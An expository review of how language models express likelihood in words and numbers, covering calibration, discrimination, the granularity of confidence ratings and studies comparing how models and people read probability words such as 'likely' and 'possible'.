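# Coarse and fine-grained expressions of likelihood in language models

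## The three-setting claim and how to test it on a model

Large language models often have to state how likely it is that a treatment will work, that a bill will pass, or that their own last answer was right. They can do so in words ("probably", "almost certainly") or in numbers, and in either form they can use many grades of likelihood or very few. The psychologist Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge probabilities, said that most people have only three settings: "gonna happen", "not gonna happen" and "maybe". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recount the remark in *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Slate Star Codex (2016) reproduces.

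The joke was offhand and about thirty years old when Tetlock and Gardner wrote it down, but it makes a claim definite enough to test. Someone with three settings can distinguish between impossible, certain and uncertain events, but treats a 30% chance and a 70% chance as the same. Tetlock and Gardner's example is a meeting about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA officers' estimates averaged around 70%, and President Obama replied, "This is fifty-fifty," which on the three-setting reading just meant "maybe".

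Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, tells the story with slightly different figures (estimates from 35% to 95%, with a median of about 75%) and adds a thought experiment. Suppose friends watching basketball had given Obama the same spread of estimates for Duke beating Ohio State. Tetlock expects that Obama would have put the odds at three to one for Duke. If so, his coarse answer about bin Laden reflected a norm about how precisely people may speak on national security, and he could have been more precise. A model may likewise use only three grades of likelihood in ordinary prose but express more when asked for a number.

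In survey data, few people literally use only three settings when they state probabilities. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) examined seven rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, from 2002 to 2014. Each round had 16,000 to 20,400 respondents and 22 to 38 questions about the percent chance of some event. Only 2% to 4% of respondents in a round used only 0, 50 and 100, and another 2% to 3% used only 0 and 100. Most gave at least one answer at another multiple of 5.

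This is a lenient test, since a single answer of 30 takes a respondent out of the three-setting group. People evidently have more than three settings, but their individual answers are closer to Tversky's joke, because many are 0, 50 or 100. On the chance of living to 75, 22% of responses were 50 and another 20% were 0 or 100. Depending on the question, those three values made up between about a quarter and about four fifths of responses. About half of the respondents also gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so rounding is heaviest around "maybe".

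### Words, numbers and hedges

A model could be coarse in three tasks. It could distinguish poorly between verbal probability expressions, which are phrases for how likely something is, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". It could round heavily when asked for a number. It could also use few hedges (wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I think" or "possibly") in ordinary answers. Good performance on one task is weak evidence about the others, because a model that maps "likely" to a sensible percentage may still never write "likely" when it has reason to.

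The first task is harder because the words are vague. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Their chief, Sherman Kent, then asked each of them what the phrase meant, and the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models convey doubt, cites experiments in which "possible" covered anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model that interprets "possible" as broadly as people do is matching human usage. It would be coarse in Tversky's sense if it treated "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" as interchangeable.

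Numbers are less exact than they look. Ulmer and colleagues point out that listeners take round numbers as approximate and a figure like 52 as precise, and that speakers round partly to avoid committing themselves. A reply of 50% is especially hard to interpret because it may be an estimate or may mean "I have no idea". Some survey researchers suspect that many of the 50s in their data mean the latter.

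The range of likelihoods also depends on what is being judged. The chance that a bill will pass by June can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but confidence in one's own answer is rarely near zero, because the speaker has normally picked the option that seemed best. The best of four options has a probability of at least 25%, and the better of two has at least 50%.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For every model, the most common rating was 90, 95 or 100, and the three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of the total. This alone doesn't show that the models have only three settings, because they were right 68% to 81% of the time, on questions where "not going to happen" was hardly ever the appropriate reply. The concentration of high ratings may well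 be overconfidence, and it may hide real differences between answers. Only questions about events, some of which happen and some of which don't, can show whether the bottom setting exists.

### Calibration, discrimination and granularity

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. For example, 45% of the answers it gives with 45% confidence are correct. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c for every c. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

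Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the numbers separate true claims from false ones no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

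Granularity is how many different levels of likelihood a speaker uses and how evenly the speaker uses them. Dai and Wang count the distinct values, add up the share of the three most common, and compute the entropy in bits, which rises as a speaker spreads answers over more values. Equal use of all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 would give 6.66 bits, and equal use of just three values would give 1.58. Their six models ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits and used 15 to 28 distinct values each. Entropy can show that a speaker is coarse, but one also has to look at where the values lie, because a model stuck near certainty and a model with Tversky's three settings can have the same entropy.

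The table below shows three invented speakers, each with exactly one of the three properties. All three forecast the same ten events, seven of which happened.

| Speaker | Forecasts for the 7 events that happened (%) | Forecasts for the 3 that did not (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Distinct values | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70 for each | 70 for each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |
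| Timid | 60 for each | 40 for each | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Fussy | 4, 11, 17, 23, 29, 36, 42 | 7, 23, 38 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.44 |

The constant speaker is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which events to prepare for. The timid speaker sorts the events without error but understates every difference, since everything rated 60% happened and nothing rated 40% did. The fussy speaker uses nine different numbers, but the variation among them is noise.

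Calibration and discrimination are easy to mix up in conversation. In the second session of the master class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a forecaster who gives 0.6 to every event that happens and 0.4 to every event that does not, and called the calibration perfect and the discrimination miserable. Taken literally, this describes the timid speaker, whose discrimination is perfect and whose calibration is poor. In Tetlock's correct restatement, events rated 0.6 happen 60% of the time and events rated 0.4 happen 40% of the time, so the forecaster is calibrated but offers only "minor shades of 'maybe'". Barbara Mellers, who ran the forecasting research with Tetlock, called discrimination the more important of the two, and the one on which their best forecasters stood out most.

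These properties can also vary separately in real models. In Dai and Wang's results, GPT-5.2 had the lowest calibration error (0.08) and the highest AUROC (0.88), although three values accounted for 85% of its ratings. LLaMA-4-Maverick used 28 distinct values to GPT-5.2's 21 but did worse on both measures. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that coarseness is harmless, but it does show that the number of levels isn't a reliable measure of quality.

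The last column of the table is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast of rain scores 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the timid speaker can beat the constant one despite being poorly calibrated.

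The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so speakers get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a speaker believes q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

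Without the squaring, the rule is no longer proper. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same speaker expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for falsely saying 100%, and so does best by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. People face similar rewards in ordinary life. In the same session, the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everyone consults. The same concern applies to any score that developers use as a training reward.

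The term (p − q)² also shows how much having few settings worsens the expected score. Reporting 50% for a belief of 70% adds 0.04, while rounding 72% to 70% adds 0.0004. Mellers found that rounding makes the best human forecasters somewhat less accurate. False certainty can add little by this measure, since reporting 100% for a belief of 95% adds only 0.0025. Other proper rules penalize it far more, as Tetlock notes. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty to a speaker who reports 100% and is wrong. The researcher's choice of proper rule therefore partly determines how bad a habit of near-certainty looks.

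### How training and sampling bear on confidence

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage could change how it expresses doubt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on the same prediction task, using sample questions with good answers, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The chatbot produces many answers, and the training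 algorithm makes those the reward model scores highly more likely. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human preference with an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical result. None of these stages directly trains calibrated confidence. Human raters judge whole answers, including their tone, so if they like a firm tone, RLHF can train the model to sound firm whether or not its answer is right.

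To find out whether a model sounds surer than it is, researchers need a measure of its uncertainty that doesn't rely on its own statements. Many use intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently the model gives the same answer when they sample it repeatedly. The model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If 14 of 20 samples name the same city, intrinsic confidence in that city is 70%. The figure depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, and a high figure doesn't guarantee truth, since a model can name the wrong city in all 20 samples. Researchers can use intrinsic confidence to judge faithfulness, which is how well the certainty an answer expresses matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. It also helps show where detail is lost. If intrinsic confidence varies from 40% to 100% over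 a set of questions while every answer sounds equally firm, the wording omits differences that the model could have conveyed. If intrinsic confidence is close to 100% throughout, better wording would not recover any detail.

### Three patterns to tell apart

If asked a few hundred questions about events whose real chances cover the whole range, a three-valued model would give numbers mostly near 0, 50 and 100. In prose it would write that things will happen, will not happen, or "may" happen. Clusters alone don't show that a model is three-valued, because some questions deserve an answer of 50%. A middle group that includes events with very different chances would be strong evidence, and another measure, such as intrinsic confidence or crowd forecasts, can separate those events. Rounding to the nearest ten doesn't make a model three-valued, since it leaves eleven levels.

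In a rival pattern, the model's stated confidence stays in a narrow band near certainty whether its answer is right or wrong, and the "maybe" setting is missing or rare. On questions about events, asking about both the event and its opposite helps to identify the cause. A model with firm, consistent opinions will put one near 100% and the other near 0%, whereas a model that habitually produces high numbers will give something like 90% to both. In prose, a model expresses near-certainty by stating its answer with no marker of certainty or doubt. An early example comes from a *Columbia Journalism Review* test in March 2025, which Ulmer and colleagues cite. The testers gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

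The other rival to the three-setting claim is that a model states an answer plainly when its confidence clears some threshold and otherwise says it does not know. Refusing to answer differs from saying "maybe", which still makes a claim but expresses some doubt about it. In data, the answers the model does give would carry no hedges, and they would be right more often than the answers a researcher could get by forbidding refusals. A reader could tell which side of the threshold a question fell on, but not whether an asserted answer had a 75% or a 99% chance of being right.

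## Tests of what probability words mean to models

Researchers can test directly whether a model distinguishes between "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" by asking it what percentage each word stands for. They can then compare its answers with people's.

### What the words mean to people

The standard human benchmark, *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), pooled 20 studies in which students, physicians, science writers and others assigned numbers to 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, despite differences in instructions, context and question format. "Possible" was an exception, because people understood it in distinctly different ways. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

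Individuals differ widely around these stable averages. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, showed people probabilities as sectors of a spinner and asked how much better a given word described one spinner than another. From each person's judgements, they worked out how well the word fitted each probability. The large differences between people were stable.

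*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the same experimenters also asked for the lowest and highest probability each word could mean. The median range was about 10 percentage points for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible", so "possible" is vague even to a single person.

The meaning of a probability word also depends on context. The US National Weather Service lets its forecasters use "chance" only for rain probabilities of 30% to 50%. When Wallsten and his co-workers asked weather forecasters about medical events, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. People also tend to read a verbal forecast as closer to 50% than the forecaster intended. No word has a single correct number, so researchers can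 only compare a model with a human average or with the spread of human answers.

### Early models

Small language models from 2019 showed little understanding of probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) used pairs of sentences for which people had rated the probability of the second given the first. For example, if a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, it is certain that a man takes a picture. The second sentence appeared once with a fitting expression ("It is certain that...") and once with an expression at least 40 points off ("It is unlikely that..."), and the test was which version the model scored as more plausible.

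GPT-2 favoured the fitting version 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%. Guessing would give 50%, and two human annotators averaged about 90%. After fine-tuning on examples of this kind, RoBERTa reached 84%. A model with roughly 120 million parameters, tiny by current standards, could therefore learn the distinctions when trained on them, though it had not learned them from general text.

### Eleven expressions and nineteen models

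Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested much larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with small open ones such as Mistral-7B. They used eleven expressions: "impossible", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "improbable", "possible", "even chance", "probable", "likely", "very likely", "almost certain" and "certain". One prompt asked for only a whole number from 0 to 100, and another also asked for a short explanation. They collected ten answers per word from each model under each of these two prompts, and used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark. A third set of prompts tested whether models were consistent when converting numbers to words and back.

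When asked only for a number, the models ordered the words much as people do. They hardly differed from each other on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and their averages were close to the human ones. The clearest departure was "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The models also differed from each other more on this word than on any other.

For the average model, "possible" means about the same as "even chance". The prompt may have contributed, since it described 50 as a coin flip, which gave models an obvious place to put a vague word. Petridis and colleagues tried only one wording of the scale. The human figure is also uncertain, since the experiments cited in Ulmer and colleagues' review averaged 42%.

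Apart from the three fixed points, the models gave modestly higher numbers than people did, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 in the human data and about 96 in the models' answers, so the models placed these two words about five points higher on average. For "probable" and "improbable", the average difference was a little under four points.

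Petridis and colleagues single out negative words in their abstract, but their evidence for an extra shift with those words is weak. The extra shift averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, with a median of 0.9, and its statistical significance was borderline.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts, but it did not remove the upward shift. It also introduced odd errors. GPT-5.4 nano, one of the smallest GPT-5 models, rated "impossible" at 50% in some attempts and at 90% in one. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because its reasoning had shifted to how rarely anyone would type such a prompt.

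Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave consistent numbers for "possible" when asked only for a number, but much less consistent ones when they had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues suggest that the explanations bring out people's competing readings of the word. Ten answers per model were too few for them to test whether the numbers fall into two separate groups.

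### From a number to a word and back

A model might give a sensible number for every word on a list and still choose the wrong word for a given number. The roundtrip test covers both directions. The researchers give the model a number, say 83, and ask for the word or short phrase that best describes that probability. If it answers "very likely", they ask what probability "very likely" represents, in a separate query that doesn't mention 83. If the model then answers 90, the roundtrip error is 7 points.

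Petridis and colleagues drew 30 random numbers, ran the roundtrip five times for each, and averaged the resulting 150 errors for each model. People do well at a comparable task. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) reports tests of 18 expressions, both from words to numbers and from numbers to words, and the results were highly consistent across methods.

A speaker with only k values to choose from cannot avoid some error. The average error is smallest when the speaker divides the scale into k equal stretches and always reports the midpoint of the stretch that contains the number. Each stretch is 100/k points wide, and a number inside it lies, on average, a quarter of that width from the midpoint, so the minimum average error is 25/k. GPT-5.4 returned nine distinct values, so its minimum was 2.8, and its actual error was 5.0. The excess comes from badly placed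 values or from disagreement between the two directions.

Each model returned between 8 and 23 distinct values. This is more than three, but it is weak evidence of fine distinctions, because an erratic model also returns many different numbers. Gemma 4 8B, for example, returned 20 distinct values but was off by 20.7 points on average. When the researchers gave it the same number five times, it typically produced about three different phrases.

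The size of the error is a better test of the three-setting claim, though Petridis and colleagues don't use it this way. A speaker who always picks the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 is off by 12.5 points on average. The best possible three-valued speaker would use roughly 17, 50 and 83, and would be off by about 8.3 points. A model whose average error is clearly below 8.3 points must be conveying more than three levels of likelihood through its words.

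| Speaker | Distinct values | Average roundtrip error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 6.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 8.27 |
| *Best possible three-valued speaker* | 3 | 8.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 8.98 |
| *Speaker with only 0, 50 and 100* | 3 | 12.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 20.69 |
| *Speaker who always answers 50* | 1 | 25.00 |
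| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 26.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 27.71 |

Eleven of the 19 models had errors below 8.3, the threshold set by the best three-valued speaker. The comparison is approximate, because the formula assumes numbers spread evenly over the whole scale and the models saw only 30. Another draw of 30 could easily move the threshold by a point, so gpt-oss-20b is effectively tied with that speaker. GPT-5.5 and the other top models are far enough below the threshold that this doesn't matter. All eleven are also well below 12.5, the error of a speaker who has exactly the settings in Tversky's joke.

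A high error doesn't show that a model has only three levels of likelihood. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 14 distinct values, so its problem is inconsistency.

The smallest models, Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, all did worse than a speaker who answers 50 every time. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's final answers among its starting numbers 5,000 times, to see how often a random pairing did as well as the real one. For Mistral-7B this happened in about 10% of the shuffles, so its answers may have had no connection to the numbers it started from.

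Model size seems to explain much of the difference, since smaller models from the same developer also had larger errors. The error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. For Gemma 4, it was 7.6 points in the 26-billion-parameter version and 20.7 in the 8-billion one.

### Probability words in sentences

Petridis and colleagues presented each word by itself, but people normally meet these words in statements. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint later published in *npj Complexity*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal put 17 expressions into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us". They asked the model how probable the event was and compared its answers with those from a survey of 123 people.

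In the preprint, GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's for 11 of the 17 expressions, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's median was 15 points from people's for "likely" and 10 points for "probable" and "unlikely". The medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article for general readers, illustrates the gap for "likely" with a model that uses the word for 80% and a reader who takes it to mean about 65%.

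Tang and colleagues also tested sentences about a "he" or a "she", such as "She probably takes the bus to work". The GPT models' answers to these varied less than people's, and for several expressions the models gave only a single number. The subject's gender made almost no difference. Kejriwal's article attributes more rigid estimates to a change from "he" to "she", which seems inconsistent with the preprint, where the estimates were more rigid for gendered sentences in general.

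Changing the language had larger effects on some expressions. Translating the prompts into Chinese moved the GPT models' medians for "highly likely" by 10 points, but it moved the median for "we doubt" by 40 points in GPT-4 and 65 in GPT-3.5. The translation may explain much of the shift on "we doubt", because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from the human survey on 12 expressions. Its largest difference was also on "we doubt", at 40 points.

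A model's answer when asked how probable an event is depends both on what it takes the probability word to mean and on what it already believes about the event. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, separated the two by attributing each statement to a speaker. A typical item was "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", followed by the question of how likely Sonia thinks rain is. They used 14 expressions and began by giving 94 people and ten models statements that nobody could check, such as a claim that somebody's boss has two pets.

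Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given exactly the same number for that expression. Because people disagree, always giving the most popular number would score only 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person. The two lowest scores came from small models, OLMo 7B (11.1) and Gemma 2B (8.1).

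The researchers then switched to statements that most people and models know to be true or false, such as which city is the capital of Peru. The speaker's words should mean the same whether or not the speaker is right, but the six best models gave an average of 7 points less for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points, which would account for about half of the 7-point average across 14 expressions.

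Another 400 statements from school science questions gave gaps of 6 to 17 points for every model except Gemma 2B. So a model that interprets "possible" as 50% in isolation may interpret it very differently when it already rates the claim as likely or unlikely.

The same distortion can appear in ordinary writing tasks. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a headline for each of two short reports with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they had concluded it was. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, and ChatGPT mentioned only a "possible link". Caution about the vaccine claim is sensible, but a reader of these headlines would not know that both groups of scientists had expressed the same confidence.

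All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but left out speakers and statements, so their results don't show whether the problem persists.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Petridis and colleagues conclude that models follow human usage closely, while Tang and colleagues stress that GPT-4 departs from it on most expressions. Much of this disagreement comes from how they measure the match with human usage. Tang and colleagues tested each expression separately for a statistically significant difference, and a gap as small as 5 points in the median could qualify. A model can differ significantly from people on many expressions and still put all of them in the right order, with roughly the right spacing. Both studies find that models assign "likely" a higher probability than people do.

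The studies also differ on whether more capable models understand probability words better. In the preprint by Tang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 generally matched people more closely than GPT-4 did, but Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched them much more closely than ChatGPT did. The two groups used different human samples, sentences and measures of closeness. One group also asked for the model's own estimate of likelihood, while the other asked for the speaker's. A model with stronger expectations about film festivals or restaurants could therefore score worse even if it understood the words equally well. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

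The two 2024 studies agree that models' answers for a given word vary less than those of a group of people. This differs from the collapse that Tversky described. If a model always answers 20 for "unlikely" and 75 for "likely", its answers vary less than a crowd's, but it still gives the two words very different numbers.

### Understanding the words and using them

The headline on Kejriwal's article says that chatbots "mean 80% when they say 'likely'". Petridis and colleagues warn that patients who read that side effects are "unlikely" may think the risk is lower than the model's estimate. Both claims assume that a model uses the same scale to choose probability words as it does to interpret them, which requires it to start from a probability and choose a word to match.

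In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues tested how a 2023 version of GPT-4 chose probability phrases to describe data. They gave it 20 numbers, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked how likely the next specimen was to be below 99. The model had to choose from a list of five phrases running from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not", or from a shorter list of "likely", "maybe" and "unlikely". In one example, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, so the probability was about 60% and the right choice was "maybe".

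GPT-4 did better than chance on every measure. However, it often gave the same answer throughout a series of questions as the true probability rose or fell, and its score dropped steeply when the researchers required its word to change whenever the correct word did. This looks more like Tversky's joke than anything in the roundtrip results does. Poor estimation may be partly responsible, because telling the model to calculate the probability first made it somewhat more likely to pick the right phrase.

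In each of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that the answer should contain a probability word. Petridis and colleagues supplied the number and let the models choose the phrase, while Tang and colleagues supplied the phrases and had GPT-4 estimate the probability. A model answering an ordinary question has to decide whether to express doubt, estimate the probability and choose the phrase itself. Its hedges may follow a different scale from the one it gives on request. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted values to GPT-4o's own hedges and found that several were far from the human ones.

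## Tests of the numbers models give for their confidence

In the roundtrip test, 11 of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues studied seemed to convey more than three levels of likelihood, but the researchers supplied the probabilities. A model that rates its own confidence has to choose the number itself, and it usually picks from a very small set.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

Dai and Wang tested six models, which put 78% to 92% of their confidence ratings on three values. The questions came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 academic subjects; GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems; and TruthfulQA, which covers topics on which many people hold false beliefs. The prompt defined a rating of 0 as "no confidence at all" and 100 as "absolute certainty".

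The entropies given earlier, 0.95 to 1.88 bits, mean that the models used an effective number of about two to four levels (2 raised to the power of the entropy). Equal use of the whole scale would give 101.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Accuracy at that rating | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 3.7 |
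| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 1.9 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 2.0 |

The models' effective numbers of confidence levels are probably somewhat higher than the entropies Dai and Wang report would imply. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one rating 68% of the time and two others a further 24% of the time. Those shares require an entropy of at least 1.16 bits, but Dai and Wang report 0.95. The shares and counts of distinct values they report imply about three effective levels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between four and eight for LLaMA-4-Maverick.

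That is still very few levels, but they differ from the ones in Tversky's joke. They all lie near the top of the scale, so almost all are degrees of "gonna happen" rather than "maybe". The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings spanned about 12 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's spanned about 7.

Dai and Wang tested whether the high ratings were justified by checking how often each model was right when it gave the rating it used most. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it rated 100, and Qwen3-30B on 71%. For all six models, accuracy was 10 to 29 points below the rating.

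The size of these gaps is uncertain. Dai and Wang reported that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the GSM8K problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, but OpenAI reported 92% for the older GPT-4 in 2023. If the scoring rejected some correct answers, the models were less overconfident than they appear.

The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are also inconsistent. The model was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and 78% of all its answers, so a rating of 100 would be almost useless for predicting whether an answer was right. Even if the model had placed all its lower ratings perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. Qwen3-30B's figures have the same problem. The clustering is better supported, since two other research groups found it in other models.

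### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale to see whether the models would adapt. They measured the effect with meta-d′, a statistic from research on how well people judge their own performance. The researcher picks a cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale, and finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated above it. Each share corresponds to a position on a bell curve, and meta-d′ is the distance between the two positions.

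Meta-d′ is meant to measure how well a model's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to rate high. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are rated above the cut-off, meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0, however high the ratings are. Dividing meta-d′ by a measure of how well the model does the task gives an efficiency ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the ratings capture all the information available.

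A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results. The efficiency ratio was higher than on the 0–100 scale for all six models and for Llama 3 8B, an older model that Dai and Wang added as a check. The gains were modest, ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 (0.92 to 0.95) to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. Calibration also improved, and GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05. The 0–5 scale, with only six levels, gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model.

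Each step on the 0–20 scale equals 5 points out of 100, so a model that already rounds to the nearest 5 loses no precision by using the shorter scale. This does not explain why the ratings improve. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour numbers that are common in their training text, and that the 0–20 scale has fewer of them.

They looked for this preference in the probabilities that two open models assigned to each possible next token. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five accounted for 92% to 94% of the probability among the leading candidates. On the 0–20 scale, they still accounted for 67% to 70%, although only five of the 21 values are multiples of five.

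Raising the bottom of the scale produced a clearer failure. On a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, a model that would have given 70 on the ordinary scale should give 88. Instead, the models' ratings clustered closer to the top of the scale. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered 7.8% of the ordinary scale but only 3.1% of the 60–100 scale. GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. Raising the bottom to only 20 made no significant difference.

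The models also favored round numbers on scales where those numbers had no special meaning. On ranges such as 0–73 and 14–86, about a fifth of the whole numbers are multiples of five, but these made up 72% to 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings and 80% to 82% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On a range from 3 to 38, many replies fell outside the range, including 21% of Qwen3-30B's. These models were partly choosing familiar high numbers regardless of what the ends of the scale meant.

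### Good ranking with few levels

A business might let a model decide the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) examined how finely such a business could set the confidence threshold for human review. They tested nine models on three sets of yes/no questions, which gave 25 usable pairs of model and question set.

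They first converted each rating into a probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence became a 5% chance of "yes". This matters for Tversky's claim because ratings that are all near 95 can represent both "going to happen" and "not going to happen", leaving only "maybe" missing on yes/no questions.

Sun and colleagues counted an equally confident "yes" and "no" as one level, since the business would accept both or neither. A single stated number gave between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of cases shared the most common level. GPT-5-nano had only one level on each question set. GPT-4o-mini had two on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so a business using it there could accept either every case or only the higher-confidence group.

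The converted probabilities still ranked the cases well. Sun and colleagues measured how well they put "yes" cases above "no" cases, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. The average was 0.80, and the strong models all scored higher. However, much of a model's score comes simply from answering correctly, because the conversion puts its "yes" answers above its "no" answers. High scores are easier to get on this measure than on AUROC as defined earlier, which measures whether right answers got higher ratings than wrong ones.

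Recalibration can't make a model's confidence levels more fine-grained. It replaces each stated number with a more accurate one, usually based on how often answers with that number were right in the past. If 95 should have been 85, every answer rated 95 becomes 85. The new probabilities may be well calibrated, but a rule based only on the stated number can't distinguish between answers that were given the same one. It can also map two stated numbers to the same probability, which leaves fewer levels than before.

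To get the new information that additional levels require, Sun and colleagues queried the model ten times per case. In one version, the ten queries were narrower questions, such as whether two sentences share many words. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to cases with known answers and used it to combine the ten replies into one probability. The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the highest was 282. The share of cases at the most common level fell from 58% to 3%.

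These extra levels improved the ranking in only 4 of the 25 pairs, or 9 when the ten queries were rewordings of the original question. Mainly weaker models improved. GPT-4.1 mini went from 6 levels to the maximum of 282 on MNLI, and its ranking got slightly worse. For strong models, then, the few original levels already held most of the useful information. The finer scale mainly gave the business more choice about where to set its threshold.

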